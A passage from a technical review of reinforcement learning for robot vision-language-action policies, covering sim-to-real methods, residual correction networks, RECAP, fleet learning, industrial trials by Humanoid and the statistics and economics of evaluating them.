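Li and colleagues made their policy explore more by making its choices more random and by letting the probability of an action rise by up to 28% in one update instead of the usual 20%. Each change improved results by 10% to 15%. The policy also learned methods that were not in the demonstrations and that cloning alone would not have favored, such as pushing an object into place instead of grasping it.

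Chen and colleagues report gains of a similar size with flow-matching models. Across four benchmarks, π0's average success rate rose from 51% to 80%, and that of its successor, π0.5, rose from 56% to 87%. The improvement generally carried over to altered versions of the practised scenes, but success on tasks that differed from the practised ones fluctuated without a clear gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL mostly refined the robot's movements and did little to help it take on new tasks.

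All these scores come from the simulator in which the policy practised, so none of them reflects the sim-to-real gap. Li and colleagues also tested simulation-trained policies on a real robot, without using any real recordings. The policies averaged 39% across four tasks, ranging from 10% to 70%, which was well ahead of imitation alone but far too low for a factory.

### Practising in simulation without forgetting the real robot

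Long practice in a simulator can make a policy worse on the real robot, because each update adjusts the network to simulated images and physics. Shi and colleagues counter this by continuing to clone the real demonstrations during RL. Training minimises

L = L(RL) + β L(BC)

where L(RL) is the usual RL loss, L(BC) is the cloning loss on real recordings, and β sets how much the recordings count. If an update would improve the simulated result but make the policy fit the real recordings much worse, the second term pushes back.

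They tested the method on a real arm with two models, OpenVLA and π0.5. The table shows the results for π0.5.

| Task | Trials per method | Cloned from real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations added | RL in simulation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a bowl | 64 | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| Push the cube of a named colour | 60 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0% | 10% | 65% |
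| Close a drawer | 20 | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| Average of the four tasks | | 27% | 46% | 66% |

OpenVLA's average rose in the same way, from 9% to 40% with simulated demonstrations and then to 64% with RL. RL therefore added 20 to 24 percentage points on hardware.

For π0.5, opening the drawer accounts for about two-thirds of RL's gain. The robot opened it in 2 of 20 attempts before RL and 13 of 20 after, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The improvement with the bowl, from 44 to 52 successes in 64 attempts, could be chance. Shi and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each combination of method and task, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

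Removing the real recordings from both stages cut success at the bowl task from 81% to 6%. Varying the simulated scene with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds did not make up for their absence, since a policy transferred directly from that simulator to the real arm succeeded 11% of the time. Appearance was probably not the only problem, because using a video model to produce 1,000 altered versions of the real demonstrations gave 67% success, no better than cloning the originals.

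Shi and colleagues also checked whether live practice mattered or whether the simulator had just supplied better examples to copy. For the drawer, they trained an expert policy by RL in simulation, recorded about 160,000 steps, and trained a policy to copy both these and the real demonstrations. It succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 65% for the policy that practised for itself. The theory of compounding errors predicts this, because an expert's recordings contain few of the learner's own mistakes. For the bowl, copying a simulated expert succeeded 75% of the time, nearly as often as practising.

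With 20 real demonstrations of opening the drawer, the method did better than cloning from 200. Recording 200 takes about two working days, so 20 would take about a fifth of a day. Adding a full day to set up the simulator brings the human effort to 1.2 days, or less than half a day per task if four tasks share the setup. Computation then took about 11 hours, mostly for RL on two high-end processors. For one simple task, the saving in human effort is useful but modest, and it would disappear if the simulator took a week to build.

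Precise work remained difficult. In a further test, the robot had to insert a peg 2 cm wide into a hole 2.25 cm wide, and RL raised success from 32.5% to 42.5%. *IndustReal*'s specialised policies had handled much tighter fits more reliably, but they used accurate design models, while Shi and colleagues' policy used images from a single colour camera.

### Leaving the large model alone

Instead of changing the VLA, a developer can freeze it and train a small residual policy to correct its commands, much as Siemens's engineers did with a conventional controller in 2018. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLaRL*, a study from Microsoft Research Asia, trained the corrections entirely in simulation. The arm executes

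a = a(VLA) + 0.1 × a(RL)

where a(VLA) is the large model's command and a(RL) is the correction, each on a scale from −1 to 1. If the VLA moves the gripper to the right at 0.5, the residual policy can change this to anything between 0.4 and 0.6. That may be enough to line the gripper up with a ring, but it can't turn the arm around if the VLA is reaching for the wrong one.

With this design, Saito and colleagues didn't need the probability of the VLA's action. They trained the residual policy with TD3, an algorithm that estimates the value Q of each action, much as QT-Opt did. The original model also keeps all its abilities, because training never changes it.

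Differences between simulated and real images are still a problem for the residual policy, because its inputs include the list of numbers with which the VLA internally represents the scene and the instruction, along with the VLA's command, the arm's position and the force on the wrist. A simulated picture and a photograph of the same scene produce different lists. Saito and colleagues therefore trained a third network, the mapper, to convert the simulated lists into ones resembling those from real images, and trained the residual policy on the converted lists. On the real robot, the lists come from real images, so the mapper is no longer needed.

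Saito and colleagues tested two VLAs, Flower and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, on four tasks, with 40 real trials for each combination. Success rose in all eight cases. If the corrections had made no difference and success were equally likely to rise or fall in each case, that would happen only once in 256 times. Flower's success rate rose from 67.5% to 100% at pressing a button and from 22.5% to 50% at pushing a block. GR00T N1.7's rose from 17.5% to 45% at stacking cups. Flower gained little at stacking cups, even though it had gained more in simulation.

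Without the mapper, the corrections made the robot fail all 40 attempts at pushing a block and all 40 at stacking cups, although the VLA alone sometimes succeeded at each task. Even a correction limited to a tenth of the command range can spoil a movement if the small network interprets the scene incorrectly. Factory operators would want a way to detect this and switch the corrections off.

The improvement may extend to new objects. Successes in 40 attempts rose from 16 to 23 with blocks of unfamiliar shapes, and from 22 to 25 with cups of new colours. Neither increase is large enough to rule out chance.

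| | Updating the VLA | Adding a residual policy |
|---|---|---|
| What RL can change | The whole method, such as pushing instead of grasping | Small details of each movement |
| Main risk | Forgetting what worked on the real robot | Wrong corrections to a good movement |
| Use of real recordings | Continued cloning during RL | Training the mapper and guiding the corrections |
| Adding another task | More training of the large model | Another small network |

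Shi and colleagues took a middle course, freezing most of π0.5 and training only the part that generates actions. For the bin-picking arm, a residual policy looks like the better choice if most failures are near misses. If the cloned policy uses a slow or awkward method, replacing that method requires a larger change to the model.

### Video models as simulators

Both methods need a physics program and someone to build the scene. A learned simulator, or world model, replaces the program and the hand-built scene with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens after an action, often as video. In principle it could simulate cloth, cables and food, for which good equations are hard to write.

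However, large world models are slow, and RL needs a great many predictions. Paxton (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, presents a solution by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt. A large model predicts how each attempt will unfold, and a small one estimates how a slight change in the action would alter the result. Suppose the small model estimates that pushing a ring 1 cm further would bring it 0.8 cm closer to the belt. That estimate gives the direction in which to adjust the push, which PPO would have to find by comparing many noisy attempts.

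A faster model can still be wrong, and RL tends to exploit errors that overestimate the robot's success. For example, the recordings might contain thousands of ordinary grips on a bearing ring and almost none on its outer edge. The model might then predict that an edge grip succeeds 95% of the time, when the ring actually slips nearly every time. If the model correctly predicts 70% for the ordinary grip, RL will switch to the edge grip. The success rate in the simulator will rise from 70% to 95%, but the real robot will fail at almost every grip.

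Such errors are harder to catch than the overlapping pegs in *IndustReal*'s simulation, where engineers could measure the overlap. A video model has no explicit record of where the solid parts are, so a ring that passes through a finger may look like a successful grip. Developers can reduce the risk by penalising policies that stray far from the recorded actions, by using several models and distrusting predictions on which they disagree, and by regularly recording new attempts on the real robot. Each of these measures restricts what the policy can try or reduces the savings that made the learned simulator attractive.

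### Vedder's forecast and Levine's objection

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robotics will follow the path of language models. Developers first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of web text, then selected better examples, and since about 2024 have relied increasingly on RL. Vedder places robot learning between the first two stages. He expects RL to come next and has "a high degree of confidence" that it will take place in simulations built from real scenes, using traditional physics simulators rather than learned video models.

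Part of Vedder's case is that imitation causes similar faults in chatbots and robots. Early chatbots learned to build on whatever the conversation already contained, so they treated their own wrong answers as evidence, much as the cloned driver treats its brake light as a reason to brake. He credits RL with removing most such faults, because a model that builds on its own errors gets the final answer wrong and earns no reward. A robot that practises in a simulator would likewise earn no reward for following a false clue, provided that the clue also fails there.

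Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, agrees with much of this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that robots need to learn from supervised examples before RL can be efficient, and he too cited language models as the precedent. But he objects to simulation as a substitute for real experience. When Patel asked why robots couldn't learn from simulators as pilots do, Levine replied that a pilot in a simulator wants to get good at flying a real aircraft, and so pays attention to what will carry over. A model in training has no such aim and learns to master the simulator itself, like someone playing a flying game for its own sake.

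Levine also argued that practice in a simulator adds no new information about the world. It lets a robot rehearse and compare alternatives, but people have to supply the facts about the world. If an engineer enters the wrong friction for an oily bearing ring, no amount of simulated practice will reveal the mistake. He expects the best simulations will eventually come from models trained on large amounts of real data.

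Comments on Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* raise some of the counterarguments. One reader argued that tennis players can learn most of the skill they need from drills before playing strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real practice a robot needs. Another doubted that simulated data would weaken a model and proposed training models on increasingly synthetic data and measuring whether their performance falls.

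Shi and colleagues' results come close to such an experiment, and they partly support both sides. When training included real demonstrations, RL in simulation raised success at opening the drawer from 10% to 65%, far more than imitating extra simulated examples did. That supports Vedder's view that RL in simulation can achieve what imitation can't. Without real data, success on the bowl task fell to 6%, as Levine would expect. Their loss function also supplies some of what Levine finds missing, because its cloning term in effect keeps training the policy for use on the real robot.

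But their simulator was deliberately rough. *AutoMate*'s assembly policies and ANYmal's walking policies transferred well without any real demonstrations. Levine's objection is therefore strongest when a policy must interpret camera images of varied objects, and weaker when the parts are rigid and a few measurements can determine the remaining unknowns.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

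Language models had a much better starting point for RL than robot models. Vedder notes that almost every new web page added something the model had not seen, and robotics has no comparable supply. He sees GPT-6 Astra as a sign of change, and says OpenAI pretrained it partly on first-person video and recordings of teleoperated robots. Even so, Shi and colleagues' general models needed new demonstrations, real and simulated, before RL could improve them at a task as simple as putting an object in a bowl.

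Language models also face almost no sim-to-real gap. A coding agent's training environment may differ a little from a customer's computer, but developers can copy software exactly, while simulators only approximate physical effects such as friction.

Breadth may be the most important difference. Language models practise on an enormous range of problems, whereas Shi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four tasks, as did Saito and colleagues. Each new task needs objects, a scene and a reward, and Chen and colleagues saw no clear benefit on tasks outside the practised set. AlphaNIST's shared policy is the best evidence that this could change, but that result is so far only in simulation.

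Vedder's forecast would look much stronger if a single model practised on thousands of simulated tasks and then improved on real tasks that nobody had simulated. A factory doesn't have to wait for that, because it needs only one policy for one bin, and its own arm makes thousands of real attempts a day. It can use the simulator for early practice and the real attempts for correction, or skip the simulator, as Humanoid did when it ran RL on its physical robots.

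## Reinforcement learning on physical robots at work

A robot that practises on the real task has no sim-to-real gap, but practice takes real time, mistakes can break things, and someone has to score the attempts and reset the scene. Since late 2025, several teams have shown that hours or days of such practice can make an imitation-trained robot much faster and more reliable. Little of the evidence so far comes from customers' factories. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), from Siemens and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Learning to Act While Waiting* that the most promising results "remain limited to constrained, lab-like settings".

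### How RECAP labels good and bad moments

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used to produce the model in the title. RECAP starts with a VLA that has already learned a task from demonstrations.

The robot first attempts the task several hundred times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

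A second neural network, the value function, then learns to predict from the camera images how many time steps remain until the task is done. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large negative number if it fails. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, and it is very low if the attempt is likely to fail.

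Next, a computer calculates the advantage of each action by comparing predictions 50 steps, or one second, apart:

Â = −50 + V(one second later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps to go, so V(now) is −1,000. If it has 950 to go a second later, the advantage is 0, because it has made exactly the expected progress. If it has only 900 to go, the advantage is +50. If it has fumbled the part and now needs 1,100, the advantage is −150.

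Each moment then gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues labelled all human corrections positive, and for most tasks they set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recorded actions were positive. The VLA trains on all the recordings by ordinary supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, its instructions include the positive label.

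A simple example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot gripped bearing rings by the left rim 70% and by the right rim 30% of the time, and that 20% of the left-rim grips and 80% of the right-rim grips earned a positive label. Right-rim grips would then make up 63% of all positive grips (0.24 out of 0.38). A model that simply copied the recordings would choose the right rim 30% of the time, but a model given the positive label would choose it 63% of the time. The next round of practice would start from this improved policy.

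RECAP doesn't need the probability of each action, which flow-matching policies don't readily provide. It also learns from poor attempts instead of discarding them. On T-shirt folding, it achieved much higher throughput than PPO with the same data. But PPO works best with fresh attempts by the current policy, and in this test it learned from stored ones, so the result is weak evidence against PPO on robots that practise continuously.

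### Espresso, shirts and chocolate boxes

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. Practice more than doubled throughput at making espresso and folding button-up shirts, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Practice for espresso consisted of a single round of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections.

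The T-shirt results are the clearest evidence for RL because the robots received no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts, spread over four robots, raised throughput by 50%. The success rate was already high, so most of the improvement was in speed.

Box assembly was harder. Throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, so a company that stopped after one round might have concluded that RL didn't work. Each round used 360 attempts with corrections and 600 others. The paper's main text describes those 600 as autonomous but an appendix calls them demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the work people did. The paper is also inconsistent about a test in which the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up. The success rate reached 97%, which Amin and colleagues attribute to RL without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes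 for that experiment.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used to package chocolates. Physical Intelligence's announcement, also titled *π\*0.6* (2025), shows the espresso run lasting from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. That is 18 hours, so the 13-hour figure may leave out pauses.

These runs are good evidence of endurance, but they don't establish a failure rate. The factory run produced 59 boxes. Even if the robot had assembled all 59 without a failure, its true failure rate could have been as high as 5%.

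### Small networks that edit a large model's commands

RECAP retrains the whole VLA after each batch of attempts. Physical Intelligence also has a faster method for short, precise movements, described in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). During practice, the method trains a small policy to edit the VLA's commands and leaves the VLA itself unchanged.

The small policy needs to know what the VLA has recognised in the camera images, but the VLA's internal representation is too large for it to learn from quickly. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress that representation into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A second network had to reconstruct the original from the token, which forced the token to keep the important information. The small policy receives the token, the robot's position and the VLA's proposed commands for the next fifth of a second. Training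 minimises

L = −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the policy's input, ã is the VLA's proposal, a is the edited version and Q is the estimated return. Suppose that moving a plug sideways raises its estimated chance of going in by 4 percentage points per millimetre, and that β is 0.02 per square millimetre. The best edit is then 1 mm, because beyond that the penalty grows faster than the benefit. Saito and colleagues' residual policy could change a command by at most a tenth of its scale, but here a larger change is possible if the expected gain is big enough.

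Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. For each task, they collected one to ten hours of demonstrations, then 15 minutes to five hours of RL data. Success at the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The robot became up to three times as fast at the hardest part of each task. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. If the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done.

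EXPO-FT, a method from a Stanford team (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), also edits the commands of a VLA. The VLA proposes several short sequences of commands, and a small policy adds a limited correction to each. A third network estimates the return of every original and edited sequence, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate, which may be one of the originals.

Dong and colleagues tested a robot on eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg, potting a pool ball and putting a flower in a bottle. Before RL, the robot succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 trials per task. It then practiced each task, which produced 14 to 35 minutes of data per task (19.1 on average). After this practice, it succeeded in all 30 trials of every task.

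People corrected the robot during practice, but most of its improvement came from learning from reward, since a version of DAgger that learned only from human corrections averaged 22.1 out of 30.

Both methods learn quickly partly because they reuse each attempt many times, whereas PPO soon needs new attempts. But the reported training times are shorter than the time a factory would have to set aside. Dong and colleagues' 19 minutes don't include the initial demonstrations or the resets between attempts. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, five minutes of data on the critical part of the task took about 40 minutes to collect.

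### What 30 successes out of 30 can show

A robot that succeeds in all 30 trials of a test could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. A robot that fails one time in 20 would pass such a test 21% of the time. On a line with 3,000 cycles a day, it would fail about 150 times a day.

Dong and colleagues' eight tests together produced 240 successes in 240 trials. If the trials were independent, this puts the average success rate across the tasks above 98.8%, even if some tasks were harder than others, although any single task could still have a lower rate. An average of 98.8% would mean 36 failures in 3,000 cycles. The tests can't establish a rate of 99.9%, since a robot with an average of 99% would have about a 9% chance of succeeding in all 240 trials.

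The improvement over imitation is much more certain. On the tasks with the smallest gains, the robot succeeded 30 times out of 30, up from 23. If RL had no effect, a difference that large would appear in only about one in 100 such comparisons. Dong and colleagues have shown convincingly that RL helped, but they have not shown that the robot is ready for a production line.

### Humanoid's three industrial tasks

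The company Humanoid trained its robots on tasks it hopes to sell. Its system, KinetIQ Ascend, updates the vision-language-action model (VLA) with PPO, adding noise to the flow-matching steps much as Chen and colleagues did in simulation.

| Task | Robot time for RL | Change in hourly throughput | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings (+42%) | 60% to 67% of grasp attempts |
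| Handing bottles from a tote to a person | About 3 days | +85% | 80% to 98% |
| Lifting totes with both arms | About 4 days | 122 to 279 totes (+129%) | 77.6% to 98.9% |

The low grasp rate for rings is less serious than it looks because the robot tried again after a miss and needed no human help during the tests. It moved about 2.2 rings per cycle both before and after RL, so nearly all of the gain came from cutting the cycle from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds.

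Humanoid gained this speed in stages. Speeding up a cloned policy's movements doesn't make the gripper close any faster, so the arm may pull back before the gripper has hold of the ring. In one run, a 25% increase in speed cut the average reward from about 0.8 to 0.4. Humanoid trained the policy until its reward recovered, then raised the speed again, to 1.5 times the original. Going straight to that speed would have produced too few successes for the policy to learn from.

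RL trained the robot only to pick rings, but the robot could still place them on the conveyor afterwards. In the handover task, the robot practised only with water bottles, yet throughput also rose by 40% with snack cans and by 13% with small bags. A factory might therefore be able to train a robot on a few representative parts instead of its whole range.

Long training runs also exposed a fault that could easily go unnoticed in a short experiment. To keep the robot's motion smooth, the policy starts each new plan by copying the part of the old plan that the robot is still carrying out. RL gave no reward for copying this part accurately, so new plans gradually matched the old ones less closely. The idle arm began to wander, and eventually training broke down. Humanoid fixed this by adding an imitation loss for the copied part.

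Humanoid doesn't give the number of evaluation trials. A 98.9% success rate implies at least 87, because a single failure in fewer trials would give a lower percentage. With 87 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 94%.

### The gain that was not real

In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, evidently because conditions had become easier and not because RL had improved the policy. Throughout the run, the company let the original policy control about one attempt in ten. That policy's reward rose just as much, although its training had stopped before the run began.

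Comparing a test before training with one afterwards would have made the whole increase look like the effect of RL. As gripper pads wear down, for example, conditions can also get harder and hide a real improvement. Humanoid measured all its published gains against the original policy running during the same period. This is the same idea as Lyft's alternation between its old and new systems, and it makes the results more credible despite the missing trial counts.

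Humanoid is less careful in its forecast that more training on the real robot should be enough to reach its 99.9% target. It bases this on real-robot training having so far followed the same curve as training in simulation, where success eventually reached 100%. But at 279 totes an hour, the robot would have to work continuously for about 15 days to collect 100 examples of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 lifts. A simulation also includes damaged totes only if someone thinks to add them.

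### Why Humanoid trains on real robots

Humanoid develops its methods in simulation because experiments there are quick and need no robot. It trains the final policies on hardware, partly because it would be hard to model every gripper, object and contact accurately for each of many customers. On hardware, the policy also learns with the exact delays and motor limits it will face at work.

Humanoid's other, commercial reason is that it wants robots to keep learning after customers receive them. It plans to treat each rescue by a supervisor as a failure that the policy should learn to avoid. The same training system would then run in the company's laboratory and at the customer's site. A simulator can't supply these new failures, although engineers could use them to improve it.

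However, a supervisor might step in for reasons unrelated to the robot's last action. The customer would also have to retest the robot after every update, preferably comparing it with the current version on the same shift.

### Force limits, resets and slow models

RL has to try actions that might turn out badly, and a strong robot arm can damage itself trying them. Humanoid's arms yield when they hit something, but a joint at the end of its travel can't yield further. A separate program therefore monitors the force at the wrist. If the force passes a limit, the program stops the arm and replays the arm's recent commands in reverse to pull it away.

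When the robot presses too hard, the force stop ends the attempt, and the robot loses the reward it would have earned for finishing. Over a training run, it learned to trigger the stop less often. A policy cloned from demonstrators who pressed too hard gets no comparable training signal to press more lightly. The force stop protects the machinery but reacts only after contact, so a workplace would still need independent safeguards for people.

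The need to reset the task after each attempt limits robots' practice more often than safety does. Xu and colleagues needed a person to judge each attempt, correct mistakes and, during training, decide when the small policy should take over. Dong and colleagues wrote programs that detected success with over 95% accuracy, but people still reset some of the tasks. QT-Opt avoided most of this work because its robots could drop objects back into the bin. A robot that tightens a screw would have to learn to loosen it or wait for a person to do so.

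Large models are also slow. According to Zhu and colleagues, some VLAs need more than 300 milliseconds to choose an action on an ordinary graphics processor. A gripper moving at 20 cm a second travels more than 6 cm in that time. If the robot waits for the model, its movements become jerky. If it keeps moving, the next action starts from a different position than the one the model used to choose it, and RL may reward or punish the wrong decision.

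Zhu and colleagues solve this by feeding a small RL policy the commands the robot will carry out in the meantime. The policy also gets a newer camera image than the VLA, because it doesn't have to act until the VLA has finished interpreting the scene. In three tasks on a real two-armed robot, this method improved the VLA where standard approaches failed.

### Ninety-six robots and one policy

A fleet can gather experience much faster than a single robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method called Collective Experience Learning, in which up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots shared one policy. In one day, the robots spent 660 robot-hours packing phones into boxes and completed 9,834 attempts. QT-Opt's seven arms took four months to accumulate about 800 robot-hours.

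The method is a borderline case of RL. The robots act, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat successful actions, but the method never estimates the value of an action. When an attempt fails, a program searches the successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure. The policy is then trained more often to imitate what the robots did at those moments. In a test with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when the policy copied successful attempts at random.

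Training with all 96 robots raised the success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers ran 120 trials on two robots that had taken no part in the training, so the improvement wasn't limited to the machines used in training. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Human corrections had already raised that average from 36.3% to 81.0%, which was most of the total gain. Training with only eight robots made the policy less reliable at packing phones than before.

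The researchers also tried RECAP, which scored 75.0% on phone packing. That was five fewer successes in 120 trials than the starting policy, a difference that could easily be chance. They ran only one round of RECAP, and Physical Intelligence's robots had needed two rounds to get faster at assembling boxes. RECAP might therefore still have helped with more practice.

Running the fleet took a lot of labour, because it finished 24 attempts a minute and operators had to score each one and reset the scene. If scoring and resetting take one person a minute per attempt, the fleet needs 24 people. Faults in robots, computers and networks took up only 1.3% of robot time, because the system could restart one robot while the others continued.

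The fleet study tested five tasks, all on tabletops, so its results don't show that fleet learning or RL improved the production-line G2 robots that Yang describes.

### Comparing the tests

In each of these studies, the developers of the method chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves.

| Study | Evaluation trials | Main comparison | Human help during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | About 300 per round for T-shirts | Same model, trained on demonstrations | Scoring, resets and corrections on most tasks |
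| Xu and colleagues | 50 per task for the hardest part | Same VLA without RL | Scoring, corrections and choosing when RL takes over |
| Humanoid | Not stated | Original policy, running during the same period | Not fully described; automatic scoring for picking rings |
| Dong and colleagues | 30 per task | Same VLA without RL; human corrections alone | Corrections and some resets |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 120 per task | Same policy before fleet learning | Scoring and resets |

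The fleet study best tests whether a policy works on other robots of the same model. Humanoid guarded best against changing conditions, and its tasks are the closest to what its customers would pay for. Dong and colleagues did the most to separate the effect of RL from that of human corrections. An ideal study would combine all three designs.

All five compare a learned policy with an earlier version of itself or with another learning method. A factory manager would also want to know whether the robot does better than the programmed arm or worker now doing the job. The fleet study partly addressed this by testing six people who operated the same robots remotely. The final policies' success rate was on average 16.7 percentage points higher than the operators', but a person working with their own hands would have been much harder to beat.

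### From success rates to economic value

Humanoid's figures allow a rough estimate of how soon a robot could make up the production lost during RL. If a factory takes a working bearing-ring robot off the line for five days of RL and nothing it moves in that time is usable, the factory loses about 35,000 rings, at 291 an hour. Afterwards the robot moves 121 more rings an hour than before, so it makes up the loss in 12 days of continuous work. If ten robots can use the new policy, they make up the loss in little more than a day.

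This leaves out the engineers' time and assumes that the factory can use the extra rings. If the next machine accepts only 300 an hour, most of the gain is worthless. If the factory changes its parts every two weeks and has to retrain each time, a single robot never makes up the loss.

Higher reliability could matter more than speed. The tote-lifting robot failed about 35 times an hour before RL and about three times an hour afterwards. If each failure takes two minutes of a worker's time, the original robot needs about 70 minutes of help an hour, which is more than one full-time worker can give, and the improved one needs about six. The saving would be smaller if the robot could recover from most failures by itself.

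To show economic value, a company would need to run such a robot at a customer's site for several weeks, on parts the customer chose. The site could alternate between the RL-trained policy, the pre-RL policy and its usual method. The company would report good parts per hour, minutes of human help, damage, and all the time spent on training and retraining. Humanoid's tote robot would need 3,000 flawless lifts to demonstrate its 99.9% target and could make them in about 11 hours, so the length of such a test is not a serious obstacle.

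Physical Intelligence already has a partner, Ultra, where this might be possible. Ultra's robots earn revenue by packing customers' orders in warehouses. Physical Intelligence reports that one of them worked a full shift at a customer's site with 96.4% autonomy. If that means the share of time without human help, a person stepped in for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The robot used π0.6, the model without RECAP, so the result is evidence for imitation learning. Running π\*0.6 on alternate shifts at the same site would show how many of those 17 minutes RL can save and whether the robot packs more orders.
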